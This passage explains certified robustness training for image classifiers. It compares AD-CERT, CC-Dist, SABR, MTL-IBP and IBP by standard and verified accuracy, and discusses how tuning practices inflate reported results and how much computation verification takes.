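*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. AD-CERT averages the certified loss with a term that pulls the student's probabilities on an attacked image towards the teacher's on the unaltered image. That term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

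The table shows results that Melis and colleagues collected for networks of the same general design. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then verified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet is a harder set of small photographs with 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
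| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy in every column and AD-CERT the highest verified accuracy, but their verified accuracies differ by at most half a point. Melis and colleagues found a much larger gap in a controlled comparison, where AD-CERT verified 65.2% at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.8%. But they trained both methods with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4%, so most of that gap probably comes from the settings or the choice of teacher.

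At 8/255, all this work has improved on plain IBP's verified accuracy by about half a percentage point. SortNet, whose different design limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.4% at the same radius.

### Tuning and the time needed for proofs

Even the smaller improvements may partly reflect tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same budget of 300 training trials per benchmark and compared the whole range of trade-offs between standard and verified accuracy. Older methods did much better than in earlier publications. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best choices for higher standard accuracy.

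Researchers also commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse, so many published accuracies are probably too high.

The training loss does not prove that a network is robust, so the network must be verified after training, which can take a lot of computation. Verifying the selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours, and the same networks still came out ahead. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than continually raising the time limit to gain a few more proofs.

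The certified-training benchmark in the 2026 competition uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's designer argues that better certified training has limited practical value if the proofs take too much computation.
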